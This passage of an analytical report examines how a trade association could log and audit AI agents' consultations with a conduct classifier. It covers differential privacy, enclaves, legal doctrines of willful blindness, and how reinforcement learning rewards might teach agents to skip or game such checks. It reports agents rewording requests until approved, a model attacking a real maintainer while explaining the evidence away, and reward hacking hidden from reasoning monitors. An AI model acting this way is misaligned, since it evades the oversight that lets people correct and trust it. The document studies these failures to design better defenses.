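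A newer method does better if analysts decide in advance what they want to know. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions, sorts each conversation into categories relevant to those questions, and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. At ε = 1, a model using the table correctly answered 63 percent of test questions about a public collection of chats, against 6 percent using Urania's summaries. The test favors SHIP because it was designed for such questions. Its score was lower at weaker privacy settings (53 percent at ε = 5), where it should have been higher, so a difference of ten points may be noise.

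### Why aggregates can't show intent

SHIP did badly when Chen and colleagues used it to preserve the order of topics within a conversation. Even at ε = 10, its table contained too many short sequences and failed to recover the long ones. Evidence of evasion is also a sequence, in which a refusal is followed by a changed description, an approval and then an act. The association could avoid part of this problem by first labeling each pair of questions (for example, "same act, new reason") and then publishing only how many pairs have each label. This would show how common the pattern is, but not which agent produced it.

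Better software can't remove this limitation, because the limit in differential privacy is a limit on the likelihood ratio. Compare a log that contains the purchasing agent's two questions with the same log without them. Each question can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, so two can change it by at most e^ε squared. If δ is 0 and 1 session in 1,000 is evasive, an analyst who sees only the published result can reach at most these probabilities:

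| ε | Largest likelihood ratio from two questions | Highest possible probability of evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 55 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 96% |

In the earlier calculation, a $20 review was worthwhile above about 2 percent. At ε = 1, no published result could justify even that review. At ε = 5, a result could in principle justify a pause, but only because the privacy guarantee is too weak to rely on. An association that wants evidence about one agent has to look at that agent's questions, and differential privacy can protect only the statistics the association publishes.

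Summaries without differential privacy have a related weakness. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine what a user intended and isn't useful for finding a single rare case. A model asked for a motive will also tend to give one. Anthropic warns researchers that if they ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will, even in ordinary ones. An association that asked a model why an agent reworded its question would need to allow "no clear reason" as an answer. It would also have to check a sample by hand, because Anthropic found when it let outside researchers study its data that errors are hard to catch if nobody can read the conversations.

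### Enclaves and encrypted matching

A hardware enclave can hide the log from whoever runs the analysis, which neither Clio nor Urania does. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains how outsiders can check which program an enclave is running. They send it a random number, and it returns a signed message containing that number and a fingerprint of its program. The signature shows that the hardware is genuine, the fingerprint identifies the program, and the random number shows that the message is new.

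Google uses enclaves to analyze data from people's devices. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. A device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in an enclave, gives the decryption key only to those programs. The code is open source and a public register lists the approved versions, so an outsider can check that every released result is differentially private.

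For a query log, this would make the hardware enforce use limits that otherwise rest on a promise. An employee who wanted to search the log for merger plans would have no approved program for doing so.

Enclaves still require users to trust the chip's manufacturer not to collude with the service. Cheu and colleagues' system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as how long a computation takes or how large an encrypted message is. It also wipes the model's memory after each upload so that one person's data can't leak into another's result. A stateful monitor would have to relax that rule, because it needs to remember the 10:02 question to match it to the 10:09 one. A model inside an enclave can also reveal secrets in its output, so Duddu and He add a filter that checks each answer before release.

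Cryptography allows some private analysis of logs without special hardware. In private set intersection, two parties compare encrypted lists and learn only which entries appear on both. The association could list the acts its classifier had refused, and the retailer could list the suppliers it had dropped. The comparison would show which refused acts the retailer had carried out anyway, without revealing its other purchasing decisions. The association would have to restrict each member to submitting its own acts, or a competitor could test guesses about the retailer's plans.

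Standard set intersection needs entries that match exactly or nearly so, which works for supplier numbers but not for two descriptions that share a meaning but differ in wording. Running a language model on encrypted text would solve that, but Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (roughly a word). At 200 seconds per token, a 50-token verdict on one pair of questions would take almost three hours. For now, a monitor that has to compare meanings realistically needs an enclave.

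### Unlocking an identity in stages

Anthropic runs Clio in two ways to balance privacy and enforcement. For research, it drops small groups of conversations and says it never analyzes a specific person's or customer's behavior. For safety investigations, it keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff can see these results, and Anthropic doesn't automatically act against accounts based on a group alone. Tamkin and colleagues report that these investigations led Anthropic to ban a network of accounts generating spam, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

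An association could add more steps between a suspicious pattern and a name. It would need a stable pseudonym for each operator, since a monitor that looks for near-duplicates of refused requests, as *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends, has to know which requests came from the same source. A staged design might work as follows:

1. An independent key holder, such as an auditor, replaces each operator's name with a pseudonym before the question reaches the classifier.
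2. A monitor in an enclave compares questions under the same pseudonym and outputs only flags.
3. When it flags a pair, the key holder asks the operator to compare the approved description with its own records. The association still doesn't know who the operator is.
4. If the records contradict the description, or the operator doesn't respond, the key holder reveals the name to the association's investigators.
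5. The key holder records every unlocking and its reason, and tells the operator.

The third step matters. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, revealing the operator's name after every pair of near-variants would expose 999 innocent sessions to reach 60 evasive ones. Waiting for a mismatch with the facts would reach 24 evasive sessions and expose 20 innocent ones, or 200 if confusion often causes both signs. The association would miss more evasion, but most innocent operators would stay anonymous.

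The retailer might lie about its records, so the key holder would have to demand the originals in some cases. The text of a question can also identify a retailer despite its pseudonym. The 10:02 question mentions a supplier who criticized a local official, and anyone who knows the town could probably work out which retailer was asking. Human reviewers should therefore see only structured fields and the type of change, with the full text locked until the fourth step. Changing the pseudonyms every day would make it harder to piece together a retailer's plans. Monitoring would still catch two questions asked seven minutes apart, but would miss a rewording the next morning.

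### A flag that nobody passed on

A design like this must also specify whom to tell once an investigator knows the name. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Ali in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the province is now suing OpenAI in California, alleging that the company flagged the conversations and failed to warn the police.

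The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked a court to review an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents for an investigation. Some of the conversations have become public anyway, through an American journalist whom Vennavally-Rao interviewed for *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

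OpenAI had a flagged account and had to decide whether that justified telling someone outside the company. Better detection or stronger pseudonyms would not have settled that question. If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful report, the earlier rule for when to act makes reporting worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.01 percent. A company that reported everyone at that threshold would give the police the names of about 10,000 harmless people for each attacker. Many others, including people who wanted help, would presumably stop talking to the chatbot about anything dark.

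The lawsuit concerns one banned account that preceded a shooting, and that outcome alone can't show whether the threshold was wrong. A court would also want to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned where no violence followed.

The association's choice is usually easier because a purchasing agent has an operator that can pause it, whereas telling the shooter about the flag would have protected nobody. The association should normally tell the operator first, unless there is evidence that the operator ordered the evasion. Going straight to the authorities makes sense when the planned act could cause serious, irreversible harm. The association should write down that threshold before it starts keeping a log, so that members know what they are agreeing to.

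### How long to keep the log

About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so a company that deleted flagged conversations after six months would have had nothing left for investigators to read. But longer storage also exposes more conversations to thieves, litigants and curious employees.

European law will set a minimum retention period for some systems. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. The regulation took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* report that these duties and the Act's recording requirement now start in December 2027 or August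 2028, depending on the system. Annex III doesn't list choosing suppliers as a high-risk use, so the purchasing agent would probably fall outside these rules, and the association would have to set its own period.

Large customers may negotiate to have none of their queries stored. Tamkin and colleagues mention that Anthropic has zero-retention agreements with some trusted organizations and excludes them from its safety analysis. If the association offered similar terms, its biggest members would probably ask for them first, and its log would then contain the least information about the operators with the most agents.

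The association could keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. A monitor needs the full text of questions only for as long as it looks for near-variants, which might be 30 days. After that, the association could delete the text of unflagged questions and keep the time, rule version, answer and a fingerprint of the description. An operator that kept its own copy could still prove what it had asked. In Google's system, the key service erases decryption keys on a schedule, which makes old data unreadable wherever copies remain. However, Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify that the keys were erased on time.

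## What if an agent deliberately avoids asking?

A query log records only the questions that were asked. If the purchasing agent had dropped the supplier without either consultation, an investigator would find nothing in the log and would have to decide whether the silence was evidence. Courts have a similar problem with people who deliberately avoid learning what they are doing.

### Willful blindness

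Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already believes is probably true. In the leading American case, a man named Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive it. Jewell testified that he didn't know about the drugs, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment. The trial judge told jurors that they could convict him even if he wasn't aware of the marijuana, provided his ignorance came entirely from a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

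In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that drug couriers would exploit any rule that excused it. The majority relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American legislatures. Under that section, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't.

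Four of the thirteen judges dissented. Anthony Kennedy, writing for them, objected that the trial judge had left out both the high-probability requirement and the exception for actual belief. He wrote that a child whose mother hands him a wrapped present in Mexico is innocent even if he decides not to look inside. The court's later model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both elements and protects a defendant who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

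In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a civil patent case. Under the Court's test, the defendant must both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissented again because he did not accept willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge.

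Global-Tech's subsidiary Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. According to the law firm Foley's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringement*, Pentalpha then got a patent attorney's opinion that it could sell the product, without telling the attorney that it had copied SEB's fryer. Pentalpha did ask, but it stayed ignorant by leaving out the fact that mattered. An agent could do the same by asking a classifier an incomplete question.

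The second requirement fits operators better than agents. A retailer that tells its agents never to consult the classifier about suppliers who have criticized officials has acted deliberately, and such a narrow instruction suggests that it expected the answer to be no. An agent that merely skips an optional question may not have taken any action. The doctrine also matters only when a rule depends on what the retailer knew, because under other rules ignorance is no defense anyway.

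### Section 298

American patent law treats a plain failure to ask very differently. Under older decisions of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, a company accused of willful infringement was expected to produce a lawyer's opinion at trial. If it didn't, jurors could infer that it had never obtained one, or that its lawyer had said it was infringing. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2016), the Federal Circuit abolished this inference in *Knorr-Bremse* in 2004, and Congress put the change into statute in 2011. The statute, 35 U.S.C. section 298, bars using a company's failure to get or present a lawyer's advice as proof that it infringed willfully.

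A company could avoid the old inference only by showing its lawyer's advice to its opponent, which waived attorney-client privilege. The inference also gave companies a reason to buy opinions as insurance. Willful infringement could add tens of millions of dollars to the cost of losing, and WilmerHale's *Knorr-Bremse* reports that failing to present an opinion could be "devastating" even when the defendant didn't need one to show good faith.

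Section 298 hasn't fully settled the matter. *Section 298's Impact On Evidence At Patent Trials Thus Far* (Law360, 2016) found that courts had applied the section differently in its first five years. IPDE, a blog about patent litigation in Delaware, describes a split over how the section affects enhanced damages, because the provision on those damages doesn't mention willfulness.

Both reasons for section 298 partly apply to a conduct classifier. If failing to ask counted against operators, they could have their agents send thousands of pointless questions to build up a record. This would be easier than it was in patent cases, because a consultation is much cheaper than a lawyer's opinion. And if the association had promised confidentiality, an operator accused of not asking would have to reveal its other consultations to defend itself. An association could reasonably ignore a mere failure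 to ask and penalize only steps taken to avoid an answer, such as the retailer's narrow instruction.

### People who choose not to know

Experiments suggest that people often avoid an inconvenient answer even when nobody will punish them for knowing it. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and an anonymous partner $1, while option B gave each of them $5. In a second version, chance decided whether the partner's two payments were swapped, which would make option A better for both. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half didn't.

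Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment with 54 students, half of whom were choosers. Clicking a button takes effort and a little time, and not clicking is the default, so people might have innocent reasons for not looking. Larson and Capra therefore replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the partner's payments and one that didn't, and each chooser had to open one of them. Even so, 53 percent chose not to know. The table shows how many people chose the fair option B when A really did harm the partner:

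| Group | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's payments visible from the start | 74% | 78% |
| Partner's payments hidden | 37% | 22% |
| Hidden, and the chooser looked | 75% | 40% |
| Hidden, and the chooser didn't look | 0% | 0% |

In the original experiment, people who looked were as generous as people who had known all along, so the drop in generosity came from those who didn't look. In the replication, most of those who looked also took the extra dollar, but the groups were too small to conclude much from the difference.

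*Ignorance by choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. It found that 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result.

These results apply more to operators than to agents. A manager may well prefer not to know why an agent dropped a supplier. People may also avoid information to protect their self-image, and nobody has shown that AI agents have a similar motive. An agent would still have the innocent reasons for not asking that Larson and Capra removed from their experiment, because consulting the classifier takes an extra step and time, and not asking is usually the default.

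### How often should an agent have asked?

Silence is evidence only if the agent would normally have asked. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 decisions to drop a supplier, the agent is deliberately avoiding the classifier, and that such an agent never asks. How much its silence proves then depends on how often other agents ask before similar decisions:

| Other agents that ask | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of avoidance |
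|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 20 | 2% |
| 99% | 100 | 9% |

The $20 review considered earlier was worthwhile when the probability was above about 2 percent. Silence alone would therefore justify a review only if at least about 95 percent of other agents ask, which is unlikely when asking is optional.

The association could estimate the expected rate as follows:

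1. Use members' purchase records to list every supplier they stopped buying from. The query log can't supply this list, because it omits everyone who didn't ask.
2. Match each case to any earlier consultation about the same supplier by the same operator.
3. Sort the cases by whatever affects asking, such as the model, the operator's instructions, the clarity of the rule and whether the agent could reach the classifier.
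4. Calculate the share of cases in each group with a consultation.

If 240 of 300 comparable cases had one, the rate would be 80 percent, with a margin of error from about 75 to 84 percent.

The third step matters because models differ widely, as they did in how often they used the handover tool in the software repair tests. An agent might also not ask because its operator fears the log, its training discouraged questions, or it is reusing last week's answer to the same question.

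Purchase records can also bias the estimate. If an agent realizes on its own that a plan is forbidden and abandons it, it leaves no record of consulting the classifier or dropping a supplier, so the records cover only agents that went ahead.

Repeated failures to ask can be weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance than they seem. If agents ask 80 percent of the time and each decision is independent, an ordinary agent has about a 1 in 10 million chance of dropping ten suppliers without asking once. But the decisions aren't independent if a single setting turned off access to the classifier for all ten.

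Comparing an agent with itself avoids many of these problems. Suppose the purchasing agent asks before most routine decisions but rarely when an official has written about the supplier. The model and its general settings are the same for both kinds of decision, so they can't easily explain the difference. A careful agent should ask more often when an official has written, since an answer is usually more useful when the agent is unsure of the rule. The association would need the retailer's emails to make this comparison, and it might find that the retailer had told the agent not to ask in such cases.

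### Agents that already know the answer

Jewell could claim ignorance because nobody could check what he knew. With an AI agent, an investigator can give the underlying model the same facts the agent had and ask whether the act is permitted. If the model answers "not permitted" in nearly every run, avoiding the classifier did little to keep the agent ignorant. This test works best for laws and widely discussed norms, which the model probably encountered in training, and less well for the latest version of a trade association's code.

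The UK AISI study of Mythos 5's attack on a software project, published in October 2026, included a test of this kind. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, on average, Mythos 5 needed only about four pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was real before it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. As described earlier, it kept attacking anyway.

This may not count as knowledge under the Model Penal Code. While attacking, Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated. If it actually believed that, the code's exception would apply. Its answers to the separate questions and the reasons it gave are evidence against such a belief. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, such as treating dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation. All 15 favored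 the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue.

They call this motivated reasoning. It resembles willful blindness, except that Mythos 5 had the evidence and explained it away rather than avoiding it, so a rule that only required it to ask might not have helped.

Models also often failed to consider the issue. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which it attacked included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An agent that never thinks about a rule and one that avoids asking about it both leave no query about the rule in the log, but only the second would meet the *Global-Tech* test.

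A model's answer to a separate question doesn't prove that the same knowledge was active during the task, and the answer depends on the question's wording. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The study also covered only cybersecurity exercises, so purchasing agents might behave differently.

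### A duty to ask

An association could list acts, such as ending a supply contract, that always require a consultation. Failing to ask would then be a breach whatever the agent intended, so the association wouldn't have to guess why the agent stayed silent. Vu suggests making the ethical choice the default for people instead of moralizing, and an operator could similarly have its software send the question automatically.

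Requiring the agent to ask before each listed act produces many routine questions. With the earlier figures, each question costs $10 and each forbidden act costs the retailer a net $3,000, so the requirement pays for itself if more than about 1 in 300 of the listed acts would be forbidden. This assumes that the agent would otherwise act without asking and that it obeys the answer.

The association would also have to check its members' purchase records for acts they should have asked about but didn't. Checking 5 percent of listed acts would almost certainly catch an operator that skipped 100 consultations, but would have only a 5 percent chance of catching one that skipped a single awkward consultation.

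Requiring agents to ask doesn't ensure that they ask honestly. They could send vague descriptions as a formality, or avoid the list by cutting a supplier's orders to almost nothing without ending the contract. As Mythos 5 got further into its task, it became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, so an agent should probably have to ask before it has done much work toward the act.

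### A gate

A gate makes asking compulsory, which would help most with agents that are held back less by rules than by practical obstacles. In a wider test by Järviniemi and colleagues, with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs. In the other runs, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers. Opus 5 tried in 1 percent of runs, and in the rest its reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

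Gates also block some lawful orders. If a gate wrongly refused 0.4 percent of harmless requests, as Claude Code's auto mode did in testing, it would stop about 20 orders a week at a retailer that sent 5,000. The retailer would also have to decide whether to stop all purchasing or let orders through unchecked when the classifier is down.

In the purchasing agent's case, a gate might have nothing to block. The agent can drop a supplier by placing no more orders, and a gate in the purchasing system receives only the orders the agent places. It could intercept a formal notice ending the contract, but it couldn't stop the agent from letting the contract lapse.

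### A signed receipt

The signed receipts described earlier could also let trading partners check that an agent had asked the classifier. The classifier would sign the description, the rule version, the answer and the time. Before dealing with the agent, a trading partner would verify the signature and check that the description matched the deal. It would refuse the deal if the agent had no valid receipt. Nobody would have to infer why an agent hadn't asked, and the association wouldn't need access to the retailer's systems.

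This is a boycott of the kind Hadfield and Weingast modeled, and it needs enough participants to work. A company that demands receipts before its competitors do may lose customers to them. Receipts also show the other party how the agent described its plans. Replacing the description with a digest would hide those plans, but the other party could no longer tell whether the agent had described the deal honestly.

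A receipt protects most when a forbidden act would harm the other party, as an illegal transfer might harm the bank that carries it out. It protects less in the purchasing agent's case. The dropped supplier has no deal left to refuse, and the replacement supplier has little reason to ask for a receipt because it gains from the decision.

The classifier could stop operators from showing only favorable receipts by noting on each receipt any earlier refusal of the same act. The replacement supplier would then learn about the 10:02 question, but honest operators would also have to tell their trading partners about plans they had dropped after a refusal.

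## Can training teach agents to stop asking?

An agent might also skip consulting the classifier because its training rewarded doing so. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to repeat the choices it made in high-scoring attempts more often. If attempts without a consultation happen to score higher on average, the model will learn to consult the classifier less.

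Nobody appears to have trained an agent alongside a conduct classifier and measured whether the agent learns to stop asking. The argument that training could teach this relies on arithmetic and on experiments with similar behavior.

### A reward that favors silence

Suppose a developer trains the purchasing agent on simulated tasks, and the association's rules forbid one task in ten. A completed task earns 1. A task that the agent drops after a "not permitted" earns 0, because nothing got done. If the agent carries out a forbidden task without asking, auditors catch it 5 percent of the time and subtract 3. Asking is free. The average scores are as follows:

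| What the agent does | Permitted task | Forbidden task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks and obeys | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Never asks | 1 | 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.85 | 0.985 |
| Asks, then acts despite a refusal | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0.7 |
| Asks, and rewords until it gets approval | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table is based on the assumptions that auditors use the log to catch every agent that defies a refusal, and that they accept any approval without checking the description it was based on. Under those assumptions, the log removes any gain from open defiance, but the agent still does better by rewording its description or not asking than by obeying.

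If the model starts out asking in 80 percent of its runs, its average score is 0.917. Runs without a question score 0.068 above that on average and runs with one score 0.017 below it, so training gradually shifts the model toward not asking. The gap of 0.085 is small compared with the random variation in a single run's score, but about 75 runs of each kind would be enough to distinguish it from chance. The penalty is much less noticeable, since there is a 61 percent chance that auditors catch nothing in a batch of 100 runs without questions.

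If *q* is the chance of catching a violation and *F* is the penalty, asking earns more reward than not asking when *qF* > 1. With a penalty of 3, auditors would have to catch more than a third of violations. At a 5 percent catch rate, the penalty would have to exceed 20. The share of forbidden tasks doesn't affect this threshold if asking takes no time, because the two policies earn the same on permitted tasks. If each question takes time that reduces the reward by *c*, and a share *p* of tasks is forbidden, asking earns more only when *qF* > 1 + *c*/*p*. With a penalty of 3, a reduction of 0.01 per question and one forbidden task in 100, auditors would have to catch more than two thirds of violations.

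The advantage of not asking also grows with *p*, the chance that the task is forbidden. With the original figures it is 0.85 × *p*, or 0.0085 when the chance is 1 percent and 0.425 when it is 50 percent. A model that can recognize risky tasks therefore gains most by not asking about those, so this reward would discourage the important questions most. In the earlier calculation of the chilling effect, by contrast, an operator that expected heavy penalties for violations gave up its routine checks first.

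The most doubtful assumption is that a refused task earns no reward, since an agent can often find a permitted way to do the job. OpenAI's coding agent did so after more than half of its denials. If the substitute earns half as much reward as the original task, auditors need to catch only a sixth of violations for asking to be the better strategy. If it earns more than 85 percent as much, asking is better even at the 5 percent catch rate.

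### Agents that learn when to ask for help

Training can change how agents ask questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded a language model for useful clarifying questions, and the trained model's success rate was 80 percent higher than the original's. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded agents for asking a person about the right gaps in their instructions. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking during software tasks, and vice versa. If asking is a general skill, an agent that learned to stay silent in one job might also stay silent in another, though the study didn't test this.

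*HiL-Bench* also points out that the usual training rewards don't penalize an agent for "confidently solving the wrong problem". Its own reward includes a condition that stops the model from learning never to ask.

Some developers deliberately penalize agents for asking questions. *AgentAsk* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to tune when agents working together should ask each other for clarification, taking delay and cost into account. A penalty can make even an ideal agent wait much longer before asking. In the mathematical model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is to ask a person immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. The simulated agents in *Learning to Trust* (2025) mostly stopped requesting suggestions from unreliable advisers, whose suggestions didn't help enough to outweigh the penalty for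 asking.

In all of this work, the answer to the agent's question helps it finish its task, whereas a "not permitted" from a conduct classifier stops it from finishing. A developer who rewards completed tasks therefore has a reason to encourage clarifying questions but no such reason to encourage questions about permission. An agent could become very good at finding out what the retailer wants and still never ask whether the association allows it.

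Even a reward designed to encourage questions can fail when violations are uncommon. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, gives 1 point for correctly not asking and 1 − *c* for asking a needed question, where *c* is the penalty for asking. An unneeded question scores −*c*, and failing to ask a needed one scores −1.

If the chance that a question is needed is *p*, the agent's average reward is *p* − *c* when it asks and 1 − 2*p* when it doesn't. Asking is better only when *p* > (1 + *c*)/3, or about 37 percent if *c* is 0.1. That threshold may be reasonable for a robot guessing what its user wants, but a purchasing agent trained this way would never ask about tasks with a 10 percent chance of being forbidden. To make it ask, the developer would have to raise the penalty for a missed question from 1 to more than 9.

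### Cleaner logs without cleaner conduct

A developer could also train directly on the log, for example by subtracting points whenever an agent's questions look like opinion shopping. But the score would then depend on how the log looks, so an agent could avoid the penalty either by giving up a forbidden plan or by pursuing it without leaving a suspicious record.

The association might not notice the difference. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, near-variants appeared in 60 of the 100 evasive sessions and 999 of the other 99,900. Suppose training makes near-variants as rare in evasive sessions as in innocent ones, without reducing evasion. The number of flagged sessions falls by only 6 percent, from 1,059 to 1,000. But the likelihood ratio falls from 60 to 1, so a flagged session is no more likely to be evasive than any other.

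Baker et al. (2025) found that penalizing visible bad reasoning can teach a model to conceal it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites their study when discussing the effects of pressure from monitors.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) rose by 26 percent during training, while words about hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

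If those signs track the true number of hacks, hacks rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. Someone relying on the model's reasoning would have found about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and would have concluded that hacking fell by a tenth when it had risen by a quarter. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline in mentions.

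This evidence concerns written reasoning rather than consultations, so the effect on a query log could be larger or smaller. Questions may be easier to suppress, because an agent can skip an advisory question and still do its task, while models often need written reasoning to solve hard problems. On the other hand, investigators can compare a question with purchase records, whereas they have no independent record of what a model was thinking.

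Developers could also train on the log by accident. A model that grades whole transcripts will see any consultations in them and may score a run lower if it contains a refusal. OpenAI accidentally graded its models' reasoning in a similar way, then investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Accidentally grading a log might likewise do little damage, but a developer would have to check.

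Ordinary training may also make an agent's reasoning less useful for interpreting its questions. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text before further training, and models with certain architectures, could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

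OpenAI's earlier results were more reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used had not materially reduced how well monitors could use models' reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over their reasoning and that this control fell with further training. None of these studies examined consultations. But if reasoning becomes less informative, investigators will depend more on query logs, and training on those logs will do more harm.

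### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Developers could instead train agents to understand why they should ask. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to correct misconduct such as blackmail and sabotage, which earlier Claude models had shown in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like the test reduced misconduct on the test only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, and to about 1 percent with almost three times as much text.

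Another set of examples showed an AI advising a person who faced an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples produced the same improvement as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, which contained about 85 million tokens. The model trained on the advice examples also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. Training on test-like scenarios lowered misconduct on the test but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

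If a developer trained the purchasing agent only on invented letters from angry officials, the agent might likewise learn to consult the classifier about angry officials and little else. The training would probably carry over to more situations if it taught the agent to advise human buyers on when to check a doubtful decision and to explain what the association's rules protect. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments used mostly small and mid-sized models and didn't involve optional questions.

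An agent may also lose the good reasons it was taught if its reward favors bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning that targeted harmless behavior, but they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. A reward that is 0.085 higher when the agent stays silent creates much the same problem, so the developer would still have to correct the reward.

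### Correcting the reward

Keeping query logs out of the reward is a sensible start. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn that the ability to monitor models' reasoning may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The same caution makes sense for logs. The association could extend its use limit to ban training on them, although operators would still have their own agents' questions. But keeping logs out of the reward would not change the gap between 0.9 and 0.985, because neither score depends on the log.

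To close that gap, the developer could reward the agent for asking, whatever the answer. A bonus of 0.1 for each task with a consultation would raise the score for asking and obeying to 1. However, an agent that asked and ignored the refusal would also get the bonus. If the reward did not depend on the log, auditors would catch that agent only 5 percent of the time, and it would earn 1.085.

A better scheme would give full marks for dropping a forbidden task. An agent would then earn 1 for obeying a refusal and 0.985 for defying it. The developer writes the simulated tasks and knows which are forbidden, so the marks should depend on that knowledge, not on the classifier's answer. If they depended on the classifier's answer, an agent that completes only 60 percent of its hardest tasks could score higher by describing them so badly that the classifier refuses them.

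Even with full marks for refused tasks, asking and obeying comes out ahead by only 0.015. A small penalty for asking would erase that margin, so the developer should also raise the audit rate. This is easy in a simulation, where the developer can check every task. An agent that never asks then earns 0.7, and one that asks and obeys earns more even if refused tasks earn 0. Auditing real purchases is much harder. If auditors can't tell which purchases to suspect, they have to check about a third of all purchases made without asking to catch a third of the violations.

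A bigger penalty is a poor substitute for more audits. Silence scores 0.8 on average with either a penalty of 3 and a two-thirds catch rate or a penalty of 40 and a 5 percent catch rate. But the larger penalty is applied so rarely that a developer would need about 12 times as many runs to see the difference between silence and asking as clearly.

Audits in simulations also help only if the agent behaves the same way in real work, and an agent might learn to ask only where it expects a full audit. OpenAI has reported that models increasingly reason about feedback and oversight mechanisms, and warns that this reasoning may not remain visible.

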